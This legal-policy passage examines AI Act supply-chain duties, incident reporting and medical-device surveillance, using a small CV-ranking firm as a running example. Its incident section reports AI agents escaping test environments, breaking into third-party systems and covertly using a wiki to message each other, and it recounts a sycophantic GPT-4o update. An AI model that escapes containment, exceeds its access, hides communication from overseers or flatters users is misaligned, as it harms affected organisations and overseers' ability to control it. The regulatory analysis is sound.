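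Like the paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, this one comes from CERRE. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input, though they bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft, as a supplier, would owe less under this proposal, which is a reason to look closely at what providers would lose. The argument may still be right, and parts of the paper would burden suppliers, such as the warnings they would have to give without being asked.

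Under Schnurr's proposal, providers that buy through an intermediary would lose a good deal. A developer that sells its model only through cloud companies would have no direct contract with the firm, so it would owe the firm nothing under Article 25(4), even if the firm uses the model to process every CV. The cloud company would still be bound, but it can pass on only what the developer tells it. Schnurr relies on each supplier's contract with its own supplier to secure the missing information. The existing duty is difficult to perform, but under the proposal the developer may have no duty at all, because Article 25(4) doesn't require those contracts to cover anything.

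The words "concerning that system" could narrow the duty further. The firm probably opened an online account and accepted standard terms for access to the model. The developer could argue that this contract concerns access to the model, not the firm's CV-ranking tool. If that argument succeeded, most small providers would have no supplier bound by Article 25(4).

A better reading would keep the contract as the route for information but make the direct supplier responsible for what it passes on. The cloud company would have to obtain from the developer whatever the firm needs, and could not excuse itself by saying that it had never asked. Link-by-link sharing also helps small providers here, because a large cloud company can get terms from a model developer that a ten-person firm could not.

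Schnurr also offers a useful test for which requests a supplier may refuse. The more an input affects the risks of the final system, the more the provider may ask about it. This test could also help decide how hard the direct supplier must try to get information from its own suppliers. It should try very hard to get information about the model that reads the CVs, but needs to make little effort for the software that sets the font.

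### Suppliers that rule out high-risk use

Schnurr also proposes letting suppliers exclude high-risk use in their terms. The exclusion would not protect a supplier that has a contract concerning the high-risk system and knew of and accepted the high-risk use, for example because it advertised its product for use in hiring.

Article 25(4) contains no such exception, although Article 25(2), which concerns the maker of a system that somebody else turns into a high-risk one, has one. When the legislators rewrote both paragraphs in 2026, they kept the exception in Article 25(2) and did not add it to Article 25(4). Courts would probably conclude that the difference was deliberate. Schnurr's proposal is therefore better understood as a suggestion for a new law than as an interpretation of this one.

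A developer does not have to sell its model to a hiring firm. It may forbid use of the model in hiring and close the account of a customer that ignores the ban. If the firm hides what its tool does, it would be unfair to fine the developer for not having an agreement with the firm. But if the developer forbids high-risk use and still takes money from a hiring firm that ignores the ban, the firm has an incentive to keep quiet about its tool, and the developer has an incentive not to ask. The firm then gets no warnings from the developer and does not report the faults it finds.

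Schnurr's condition about knowledge is meant to prevent this, but knowledge is hard to prove. A developer might notice that a customer sends 80,000 CVs a year, or might have promised its customers not to look at what they send. The firm can settle the question of knowledge with a short letter before it launches the tool.

> We use your model in software that ranks job applicants in the EU. This is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. Please send us the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, or tell us within 30 days if you do not permit this use.

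If the developer refuses, the firm knows it must find another model while it still has time. If the developer does not reply but keeps sending invoices, it can hardly claim later that it knew nothing. The firm may lose a supplier it depends on by sending the letter, but it is far better for that to happen before launch than in the week after a serious incident.

### A customer worth €2,400 a year

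Two companies of very unequal size have to negotiate any agreement. The firm's 50 customers send it 80,000 applications a year, and its weekly check adds 156,000 test runs a year. The developer charges one cent for each, so it earns about €2,400 a year from the firm. An hour or two of negotiation between lawyers could cost the developer a large part of that, so it will send its standard terms, and the firm will accept them or find another supplier.

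Schnurr expects competition to help, since providers will prefer suppliers that support their compliance, and reports that providers are already asking suppliers for clarity. This should work for large customers, but it will work for small ones only if the developer offers everybody the same terms. That is quite possible because most of the draft above costs little per customer. For example, a developer can write one notice about a new version and send it to ten thousand customers. Answering individual questions costs more, so the developer could reasonably limit these to a few a year outside incidents, or publish its answers so that other customers don't need to ask the same questions.

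Schnurr accepts that the weaker party to a contract may not get what it needs, and that cooperation may break down just when an incident makes it most valuable. The paper suggests that regulators may need to provide a backstop but does not say what it should be. An authority could ask a model developer for the standard agreement it offers to makers of high-risk systems, instead of asking 200 small providers whether they have one. If there is no such agreement, or if it lacks something as basic as notice of changes, one investigation would help all 200. This would also be a fairer use of the new fines than punishing small providers for failing to get an agreement from a company thousands of times their size.

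Model terms from the AI Office would help in a similar way, even though they are voluntary. The firm could ask for them without paying a lawyer to draft its own, and a developer that offered less would have to explain why. The Office would need to publish them well before December 2027, because companies often sign multi-year contracts for cloud services.

Until then, the firm's best protection is being able to change suppliers. It can run its 3,000 stored applications through a second developer's model for about €30 and keep the results up to date. Switching would still take work and might require a new conformity assessment, but a firm that has already tested the alternative can turn off a faulty model and report the fault without shutting down its business.

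## Faults in a general-purpose model that reach many systems

The small firm shares its model with the developer's other customers, so one fault can reach all of them at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of such a fault in 2025. The products affected were a chatbot, a coding assistant and general access to models, not high-risk AI systems. But the accounts show how a developer with far more staff than the firm can release a worse version of its product without knowing it.

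### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and rash decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The cause lay in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

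OpenAI's internal tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the final test, so the test was poorly suited to showing that approval was the wrong goal.

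OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days and removal about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI does not say how many people used the faulty version, but the rollout was complete, so the number must have been very large.

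Suppose the same fault reached the model in the CV-ranking tool. A sycophantic model would be more likely to accept the praise people give themselves in CVs, so applicants who call themselves exceptional would rank above equally qualified people who only list what they have done. The firm's customers receive about 1,100 applications in five days. The firm re-ranks its stored applications once a week, so a five-day fault would have a two-in-seven chance of starting and ending between checks. The firm's plan also requires a check at every model change, but the firm can only run that check if it knows about the change, and OpenAI did not announce this one proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

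The firm could also create this fault itself. If it tuned the scoring to recruiters' thumbs-up ratings, the tool would probably learn to confirm their first impressions, and customer satisfaction would be no evidence that the ranking was fair.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the faults in its Claude models to the software that runs them. The company had not retrained the models, so a customer that tracked only model versions would have seen no change.

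| Fault in 2025 | Models | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting corrupted the output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a hidden bug | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | The model sometimes could not choose the likeliest next word |

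In the first case, the servers were meant for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to them. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouting was rarer for customers who reached the model through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

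The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then picks from the more likely ones. The bug sometimes removed the most likely word, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

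Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its tests had not shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the rise with that day's traffic change. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Users' examples helped Anthropic isolate the causes.

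Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. On 9 September it gave customers the dates in a notice on its status page, which Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) reproduces. On 12 September it added that one of the faults had also affected Opus 3 (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). The routing correction was still incomplete on Amazon's cloud when the full account appeared on 17 September.

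At the initial rate of 0.8%, the routing fault would have affected about two of the firm's 220 CVs a day, or at most one every two or three days through Amazon's cloud. The weekly check would have missed it, because only about five of the 600 stored applications in the top fifth would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all five had dropped out of the top fifth, the loss would have been 0.8%, and the firm acts only above 2%. At the worst hour's rate, 96 of the 600 would have gone to the wrong servers, and the firm would have noticed if more than one in eight of those had dropped out.

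Stray Thai characters would be easy to catch, since the tool could not read them as a score. A missing most likely word would be harder to catch, because the model would still return a number, but the wrong one. Such errors are random and would probably affect men and women equally, so comparing groups would not reveal them. The firm could score 100 CVs a day twice, at a cost of €1, and see how often the two scores differ widely. If 16% of requests were affected independently, about 29 of the 100 pairs would include at least one bad run. At 0.8%, only one or two would, and normal variation could easily hide them.

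### Article 55 and the code of practice

In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55(1)(c) of the Act imposes the EU's requirement only on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

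The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out procedures for this. Under Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, a developer must set up the staff and processes needed throughout the model's life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Developers must report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission and the AI Board accept the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025.

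The GPT-4o update came before this duty began on 2 August 2025. Had the duty applied, the update could have qualified as a serious incident if its sycophancy had caused someone serious psychological harm. Anthropic's first bug appeared three days after the duty began, but worse answers are not among the harms that make an incident serious under Article 3(49). A developer will often find it hard to know what harm a fault has caused. Anthropic could count the requests it sent to the wrong servers, but not how many of the resulting answers led someone to miss out on a job interview.

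### The first reports in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models were responsible. The agents had escaped from a closed environment during an internal security test, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Days later, Anthropic revealed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

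It is debatable whether the Act required OpenAI's report. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are placed on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. However, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If OpenAI already offered it in the EU, Article 55 covered it, and the article does not limit the reporting duty to the model that did most of the damage. Recital 115 also refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that the legislators meant to cover at least some incidents that happen during development.

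It is also unclear whether the break-in did enough harm to be a serious incident under Article 3(49). Arnold and Llerena describe the financial loss as limited, and nobody was injured. The code is clearer because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed the whole code. If the five days run from when a developer learns that its model was involved, the report was due by 26 July at the latest. Bastians and Herbosch think the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. That seems right, though OpenAI's commitment under the code is a firmer basis for the report than the Act's definition.

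American law was no clearer, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the laws of California, New York and Illinois required a report. Three of the four kinds of incident those laws cover involve actual harm. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone investigates, and that reports exist to make that investigation possible. The same objection applies to the EU's definition, and a developer that must first prove serious harm will report late or not at all.

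A second case became public that September. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and submitted an incident report to the Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, warned that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned measures, but he would not say when this one arrived. The timing matters because the incident dated from the spring, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before saying anything publicly.

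The Next Web points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm from the wiki episode, so none of the code's time limits obviously applies. OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing this kind of unintended behaviour, according to PYMNTS. The company therefore deserves some credit for filing a report it might have argued it didn't owe. But a duty that depends on the developer noticing the incident did little here, because outsiders revealed it.

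OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

### The Commission's questions

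The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand corrective measures, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regnier publicly mentioned recalls on 11 September when asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

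By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. According to the same summary, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

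The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A national authority would ask the small firm much the same questions after a biased ranking. The question about the number of incidents is the most revealing, because a company could otherwise describe one event in detail and leave out others.

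In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The main dispute will probably be over the Act's exemption for research. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then avoid deciding whether the companies had to report the incidents, which would leave that question open for the next developer.

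In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check those declarations, and the wiki episode supports that request.

### Who need not warn whom

Article 55 required OpenAI to inform authorities of a serious incident, but gave it no specific duty to warn the companies that build on its models. Meyers and colleagues identified this gap and two related ones in November 2025, before the Omnibus. Suppose an insurer discovers in January 2028 that the model treats people with Turkish names worse, and tells the developer. Article 55 would not require the developer to tell the hiring firm, which would find out in March, after its customers had ranked about 12,300 applicants.

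For high-risk systems, the amended Article 25(4) narrows this gap, because the provider can write a duty to warn into its contract. A company that uses the same model for ordinary customer service has no right to such a contract. It can rely on the duty in Article 53(1)(b) to keep the model's documentation up to date, but a bug that lasts 30 days may start and end without anyone updating the documentation.

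The amended Act also does not require companies that use a model to report incidents to its developer. The information could still reach the developer through regulators, since the company reports a serious incident to a national authority, the authority informs the Commission, and the Commission supervises the developer. But no provision clearly obliges the Commission to pass the report on. This problem does not arise if the developer sells the finished system itself, because it then receives its customers' complaints directly.

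Developers of models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to report incidents, even if an ordinary system built on one of their models contributes to a death. In that case, only the system's provider has to inform an authority, under general product law. Meyers and colleagues accept that this may be deliberate. It spares smaller developers from monitoring their customers' products, and a system's provider often knows better whether the model or the system caused the harm. The Omnibus did not require developers of smaller models to report incidents.

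The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how far a fault will spread. A fault in a small model used in 200 hiring tools can harm far more applicants than one in a huge model used in a single tool. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as one better indicator. The computing threshold matters less for the CV-ranking tool than it seems, because Article 25(4) applies to suppliers of models of every size and the firm must report a serious incident whatever model it uses.

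Their remedy is a general principle of sharing information along the whole chain, supported by guidance and a way to settle disputes. This would adapt well to new kinds of supply chain, but companies would find it hard to know when they had done enough, and authorities would find it hard to impose fines. A specific duty would be easier to enforce. A developer that reports an incident to the AI Office could be required to send a short warning at the same time to its business customers, whose contact details it already has for billing, unless the warning would help attackers.

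### A shared incident database

Such a warning would still reach only one developer's customers. Companies often use similar techniques, so a fault in one model may well exist in others. Meyers and colleagues therefore propose that the industry set up a common database of incidents, and that the Commission consider stepping in if it does not.

The proposed database is modelled on two existing systems. In software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system gives each known weakness its own identifier, so that everyone who uses the affected program can recognise it. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration runs a central hub for safety information, which supports databases of accidents, findings and recommendations. Existing AI incident databases depend largely on contributions from users, and their entries lack a common structure and enough detail. The new database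 would use a standard form, ideally matching the Commission's own. Authorities and companies would see the full entries, researchers could have access, and the public would see less detail.

An entry for the faulty update in the earlier example might look like this.

> The model version released on 10 January 2028 gives lower scores to CVs with Turkish or Arabic names. The fault can be reproduced by scoring 20 invented CVs twice, changing only the name. Any use of the model to rank or score people is at risk. One system, with 50 customers, is known to be affected. The temporary measure is to switch off ranking. The fault was reported to the developer on 8 March and has not yet been corrected.

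The software comparison fits this fault well, because anyone with access to the January version can reproduce it. Anthropic's third bug fits poorly, since the same request sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and an entry for such a fault would have to record when and on which cloud it occurred. Counting is also harder than in aviation, where a crash is one event, because the January update affects one model, 50 employers and some 1,230 applicants. It makes most sense to create one entry per fault and list the affected systems under it.

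Confidentiality is a real objection, because a company in the chain may supply another in one market and compete with it in the next. But the entry above contains nothing about how the developer trained its model or how the firm's scoring rules work. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report anonymously and in aggregate. The database could hide the name of the reporting firm, which would ease its fear of lawsuits, but it would have to name the model so that other firms could tell whether the entry concerned them. Even then, a company could not use the entry if it did not know which model its product runs on.

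Publishing faults can also help people exploit them. If a certain phrase in a CV raises its score by ten points, applicants will start using the phrase as soon as they read about it. Meyers and colleagues would follow the practice in software security, where researchers give the responsible company time to correct a weakness before they publish it. During a 30-day delay, however, the hiring firm's customers would rank another 6,600 people with the faulty tool. The database should therefore send affected providers a confidential warning at once and publish the fault later. Attackers can gain little from a biased score for Turkish names, so there is less reason to delay publishing that kind of fault.

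Competition law causes a different problem, because competitors that exchange information may be accused of coordinating their behaviour. Meyers and colleagues want guidelines on what companies may share and legal certainty for companies that follow them. Such certainty is reasonable for descriptions of faults and corrections, but it should not extend to prices, customer lists or the release dates of future models, because companies can switch off a faulty ranking without them.

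A voluntary database would have the same weakness as voluntary reports from employers, since companies with the most to hide would contribute least. It should therefore accept reports from outsiders, such as the researchers who found the wiki. Someone would have to check these reports, because a vague complaint that a model has got worse is hardly evidence. The Commission is better placed than the industry to run the database. Developers already send it their Article 55 reports, and once the high-risk rules apply, national authorities will inform it of incidents in finished systems. It could therefore notice that a bank in Spain and a hiring firm in Germany had reported the same fault in the same model. Article 78 requires it to protect confidential information, so it could not publish the reports as received, but it could combine the two into one entry that names neither company.

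## What medical devices show about monitoring and reporting

Medical device makers have had to report deaths and injuries for decades, so their records are the best available evidence of how duties like those in Articles 72 and 73 work in practice. The AI Act's drafters evidently borrowed some, but not all, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Both laws require companies to collect data "actively and systematically", and both set reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days.

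### What a device maker must do

Articles 83 and 84 of the Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, require each manufacturer to run a surveillance system and write a plan for it. The manufacturer must also report what it finds. For the lowest-risk devices (class I), it updates its report when necessary. For the others, it writes a periodic safety update report at least every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III. This report must state whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, how many devices the manufacturer has sold and roughly who uses them. For implants and class III devices, a notified body reviews each report and adds its own evaluation.

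The periodic report must also give the main findings of the "post-market clinical follow-up", in which the manufacturer keeps collecting clinical data after the device is on sale. For a sepsis alert, this could mean checking what happened to patients as well as whether the software ran properly.

Article 88 requires trend reporting for non-serious incidents and expected side effects. The manufacturer states in advance how often it expects these to happen and how it will test for a change. If they become significantly more frequent or severe, and this could upset the balance of benefit and risk, the manufacturer must tell the authorities even though no single event would need a report.

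After a serious incident, the manufacturer must investigate and send the authority a final report. If it corrects devices already in use, it must also send users a "field safety notice" explaining the fault and what to do. Article 90 requires the Commission to monitor the collected data for patterns that may reveal new risks.

### What the AI Act left out

| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
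|---|---|---|
| Monitoring system and plan | Required | Required |
| Regular report on the results | Required; every one or two years for most risk classes | None |
| Outside review of those reports | By a notified body, for implants and class III | None |
| Number of users | In the periodic report | Not required |
| Follow-up studies | Main findings go in the periodic report | Not required |
| Rise in minor incidents | Manufacturer must report it | No duty to report it as such |
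| Events that could have caused serious harm but did not | Count as serious incidents | Do not count as serious incidents |
| Doubt about whether to report | Manufacturer must report | No rule |
| News of a correction | Notice to users, open to the public | Provider informs deployers |
| Suspected incidents that the public reports | Authority must tell the manufacturer without delay | Authority takes complaints into account |
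| Search for patterns across the EU | Commission must do it | Authorities inform the Commission, which has no matching duty |

Some of these omissions are reasonable. No notified body assesses a hiring tool, so none could review its yearly report. The reason for not requiring the provider to write one is less clear. The small firm in the running example could summarise its quarterly figures in a few pages, and an authority that received such summaries from 30 hiring firms could see which of them had stopped monitoring. The rule on doubtful cases would also have been easy to copy, and it would counter the cautious lawyer's advice to wait for a court to decide whether a ranking was unlawful.

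The AI Act goes further than the device rules in other respects. It covers breaches of fundamental rights and interaction with other AI systems, and it requires organisations that use a system to monitor it. The surveillance chapter of the Medical Device Regulation places no such duty on hospitals. Article 87(10) only requires member states to encourage health professionals, users and patients to report.

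### 943 reports about AI devices

The largest body of evidence comes from the United States, where manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked the FDA's public database of these reports to 823 AI devices the agency had cleared and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device.

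Most devices had no reports. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. According to the study's text, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This conflicts with the study's table, where the four product categories with the most reports account for 82%. The reports are concentrated by either figure, but the discrepancy makes the comparison with devices without AI doubtful.

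A product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may have been more diligent than others. Some users of the glucose monitor had made mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how often people use each product.

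Much of the basic information was also missing.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The counts behind the 73% figure work out to 65%, still well above the figure for all devices.) Missing location data is the worst of these gaps for AI, because the same model can do well in one hospital and badly in another. A reader of the database could not have discovered whether a model was failing only in county emergency departments.

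The categories were also unreliable. Both reported deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device. One reported injury followed a heart scan wrongly read as clear, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software.

Malfunctions made up 91% of the 943 reports. American manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Article 73 of the AI Act has no equivalent requirement, so a database built on the Act's definition of a serious incident would have left out most of these reports, including the two about failed emergency alerts.

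### Why a form for broken hardware misses a failing model

When a hip implant breaks, a surgeon can see the broken part and report one event in one patient. But if software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't prove the software is faulty, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine 100 patients who all score 80%, although only 30 have the disease. The software is clearly wrong, but nobody can tell from any single patient, and the reporting form covers only one patient at a time.

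Gradual loss of accuracy has the same effect. Suppose a tool that reads scans catches 90% of tumours when new and 80% three years later. A hospital with 50 tumour patients a year would see ten misses instead of five. A doctor who discovers one of them cannot know whether the tool would have missed it when new. Across 20 such hospitals, misses would rise from 100 to 200 a year, far more than chance would explain. Trend reporting under Article 88 is designed for this kind of rise, but it works only if somebody counts the misses.

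Even an accurate count of incidents can fail to show that a device works less well for some patients. Suppose the same tool catches 92% of tumours in nine-tenths of patients and 72% in the remaining tenth, who have darker skin or were scanned on an older machine. The average is still 90%, as promised, so no trend appears, although the tool misses tumours in the smaller group three and a half times as often. Article 88 requires incidents to be compared with the rate expected for the device, but not separately for each group of patients.

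The data for such a comparison often do not exist. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) looked at 43 AI devices that manufacturers had recalled. Only 13 had a reported clinical study, and only one of those studies gave information by sex.

Babic and colleagues propose adding a routine report to the incident form. Every three months, a manufacturer would tell the FDA whether it had significantly updated the training data or whether the device was now working in substantially different conditions, such as an intensive care unit instead of a general ward. It would also check whether similar patients got similar results and assess performance by demographic group. This is close to the small firm's plan of quarterly counts and paired test CVs. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the patients can change without the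 manufacturer knowing, so the manufacturer needs the hospital to report such changes.

### How soon recalls came

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement (109 recalls). Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for devices cleared by the same route. More than half of the 182 recalls were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

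The 43% overstates how early recalls come, because a device cleared in 2023 was too recent to have had a late one. In the study's survival analysis, which allows for this, 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year after clearance, 3.1% over the next two years combined, and 1.7% over the two after that. The risk per year therefore roughly halves after the first year and falls again later.

A fault is most likely to surface in the small firm's first year, but with two or three customers the firm has data on too few applicants to detect a gap between men and women. At first it should rely on tests that need no customers, such as changing the name on stored CVs, and run them more often than it plans to later.

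Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found weaker evidence in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices from the FDA's list until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for other differences, however, they found no statistically significant link between missing information on clinical studies and recalls. Testing before sale probably prevents some recalls, but these studies don't show how many.

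Ren and colleagues searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries, including Switzerland and the UK, and found 179 distinct safety notices about 39 of the devices. They had 686 before removing duplicates, so each notice appeared on nearly four national websites on average. Devices with European notices had a higher risk of an American recall. This is partly expected, because a notice and a recall may announce the same correction. The study starts from the American list, so it leaves out AI devices sold only in Europe.

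Problems with how people used the device were among the most common in the recalled group, affecting 12 of the 43. With an AI system, such problems can arise when a hospital uses it in a setting unlike the one where the manufacturer tested it. The employer that runs Polish CVs through a tool meant for English and German makes the same kind of mistake.

### Problems that nobody reports

The figures from Ren and colleagues also give an indirect measure of under-reporting. Of the 903 devices, 826 had neither an American incident report nor a European safety notice, but manufacturers recalled 22 of those 826. Just over half of all the recalled devices therefore had problems that neither source recorded.

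Some of the 22 may have an innocent explanation. A manufacturer's own tests can find a fault before it affects a patient, and the researchers matched records by product name, which can miss some records. But American hospitals must by law report deaths and serious injuries, and the database still contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

Babic and colleagues describe how a real problem can go unreported without anyone breaking a rule. Doctors in an emergency department find that a triage tool gives useless advice, so they ignore it. They have no injury to report, so the manufacturer doesn't learn of the problem. The hospital keeps paying for the tool, and another hospital buys it. Many of the staff who muted or ignored sepsis alerts were presumably in this position.

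Manufacturers can also struggle to investigate a fault after someone reports it. The maker of the glucose monitor told the FDA that one user had refused to help investigate a fault and that another had never replied to repeated messages.

None of these studies tested a way to get hospitals to report more. The Medical Device Regulation relies on encouragement, such as information campaigns, while Babic and colleagues call for better quality control of the reports. Asking people for less information would probably help more. A device connected to the internet could fill in the date, the hospital and the software version automatically, so the nurse would only have to describe what went wrong. This would fill some of the gaps in the table above, but it would not give a doctor who has stopped using a tool a reason to write a report about it.

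### Hiring, credit and welfare

Reporting will probably be worse in these fields than in medicine. An injured patient usually sees another doctor, who may notice the error and has professional reasons to care about it. A rejected job applicant gets only an email and is unlikely to see anyone who would notice a mistake. Recruiters don't answer to applicants as doctors do to patients, have no professional tradition of reporting mistakes, and may suspect that a report would end up in a discrimination case.

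Users in different fields eventually learn different things about their system's errors. A welfare office learns whether the people it investigated had made errors, so it can count the people its system wrongly flagged. A bank learns which borrowers fail to repay, and a worsening credit model will eventually cost it money. But banks and employers learn nothing about the people they turn down, so wrong rejections, which harm applicants, are the errors they are least able to see.

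AI medical devices usually have no reports, even though they can kill people and their makers have had reporting duties for years. An authority that receives no reports about hiring tools in 2028 should therefore not conclude that the tools are safe.

Outcomes are easier to monitor in hiring than in medicine. It can take years to discover that a scan missed a tumour, but within weeks every applicant has either been shortlisted or not. An employer can count all of these outcomes cheaply, without waiting for anyone to complain. The device evidence is therefore a stronger argument for the routine counts under Article 72 than for the incident reports under Article 73. If the firm can persuade its customers to do only one of these well, it should choose the counts.

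### Two laws for one device

AI devices are due to come under both laws. In 2025, the EU's coordination group for medical devices and the AI Board issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6. According to Hogan Lovells, the guidance counts every AI device in classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk. A device that a hospital makes for its own use normally falls outside this category. A hospital that builds its own sepsis alert would therefore usually have no duty to monitor it under Article 72, although its patients face the same risks as patients at a hospital that buys one.

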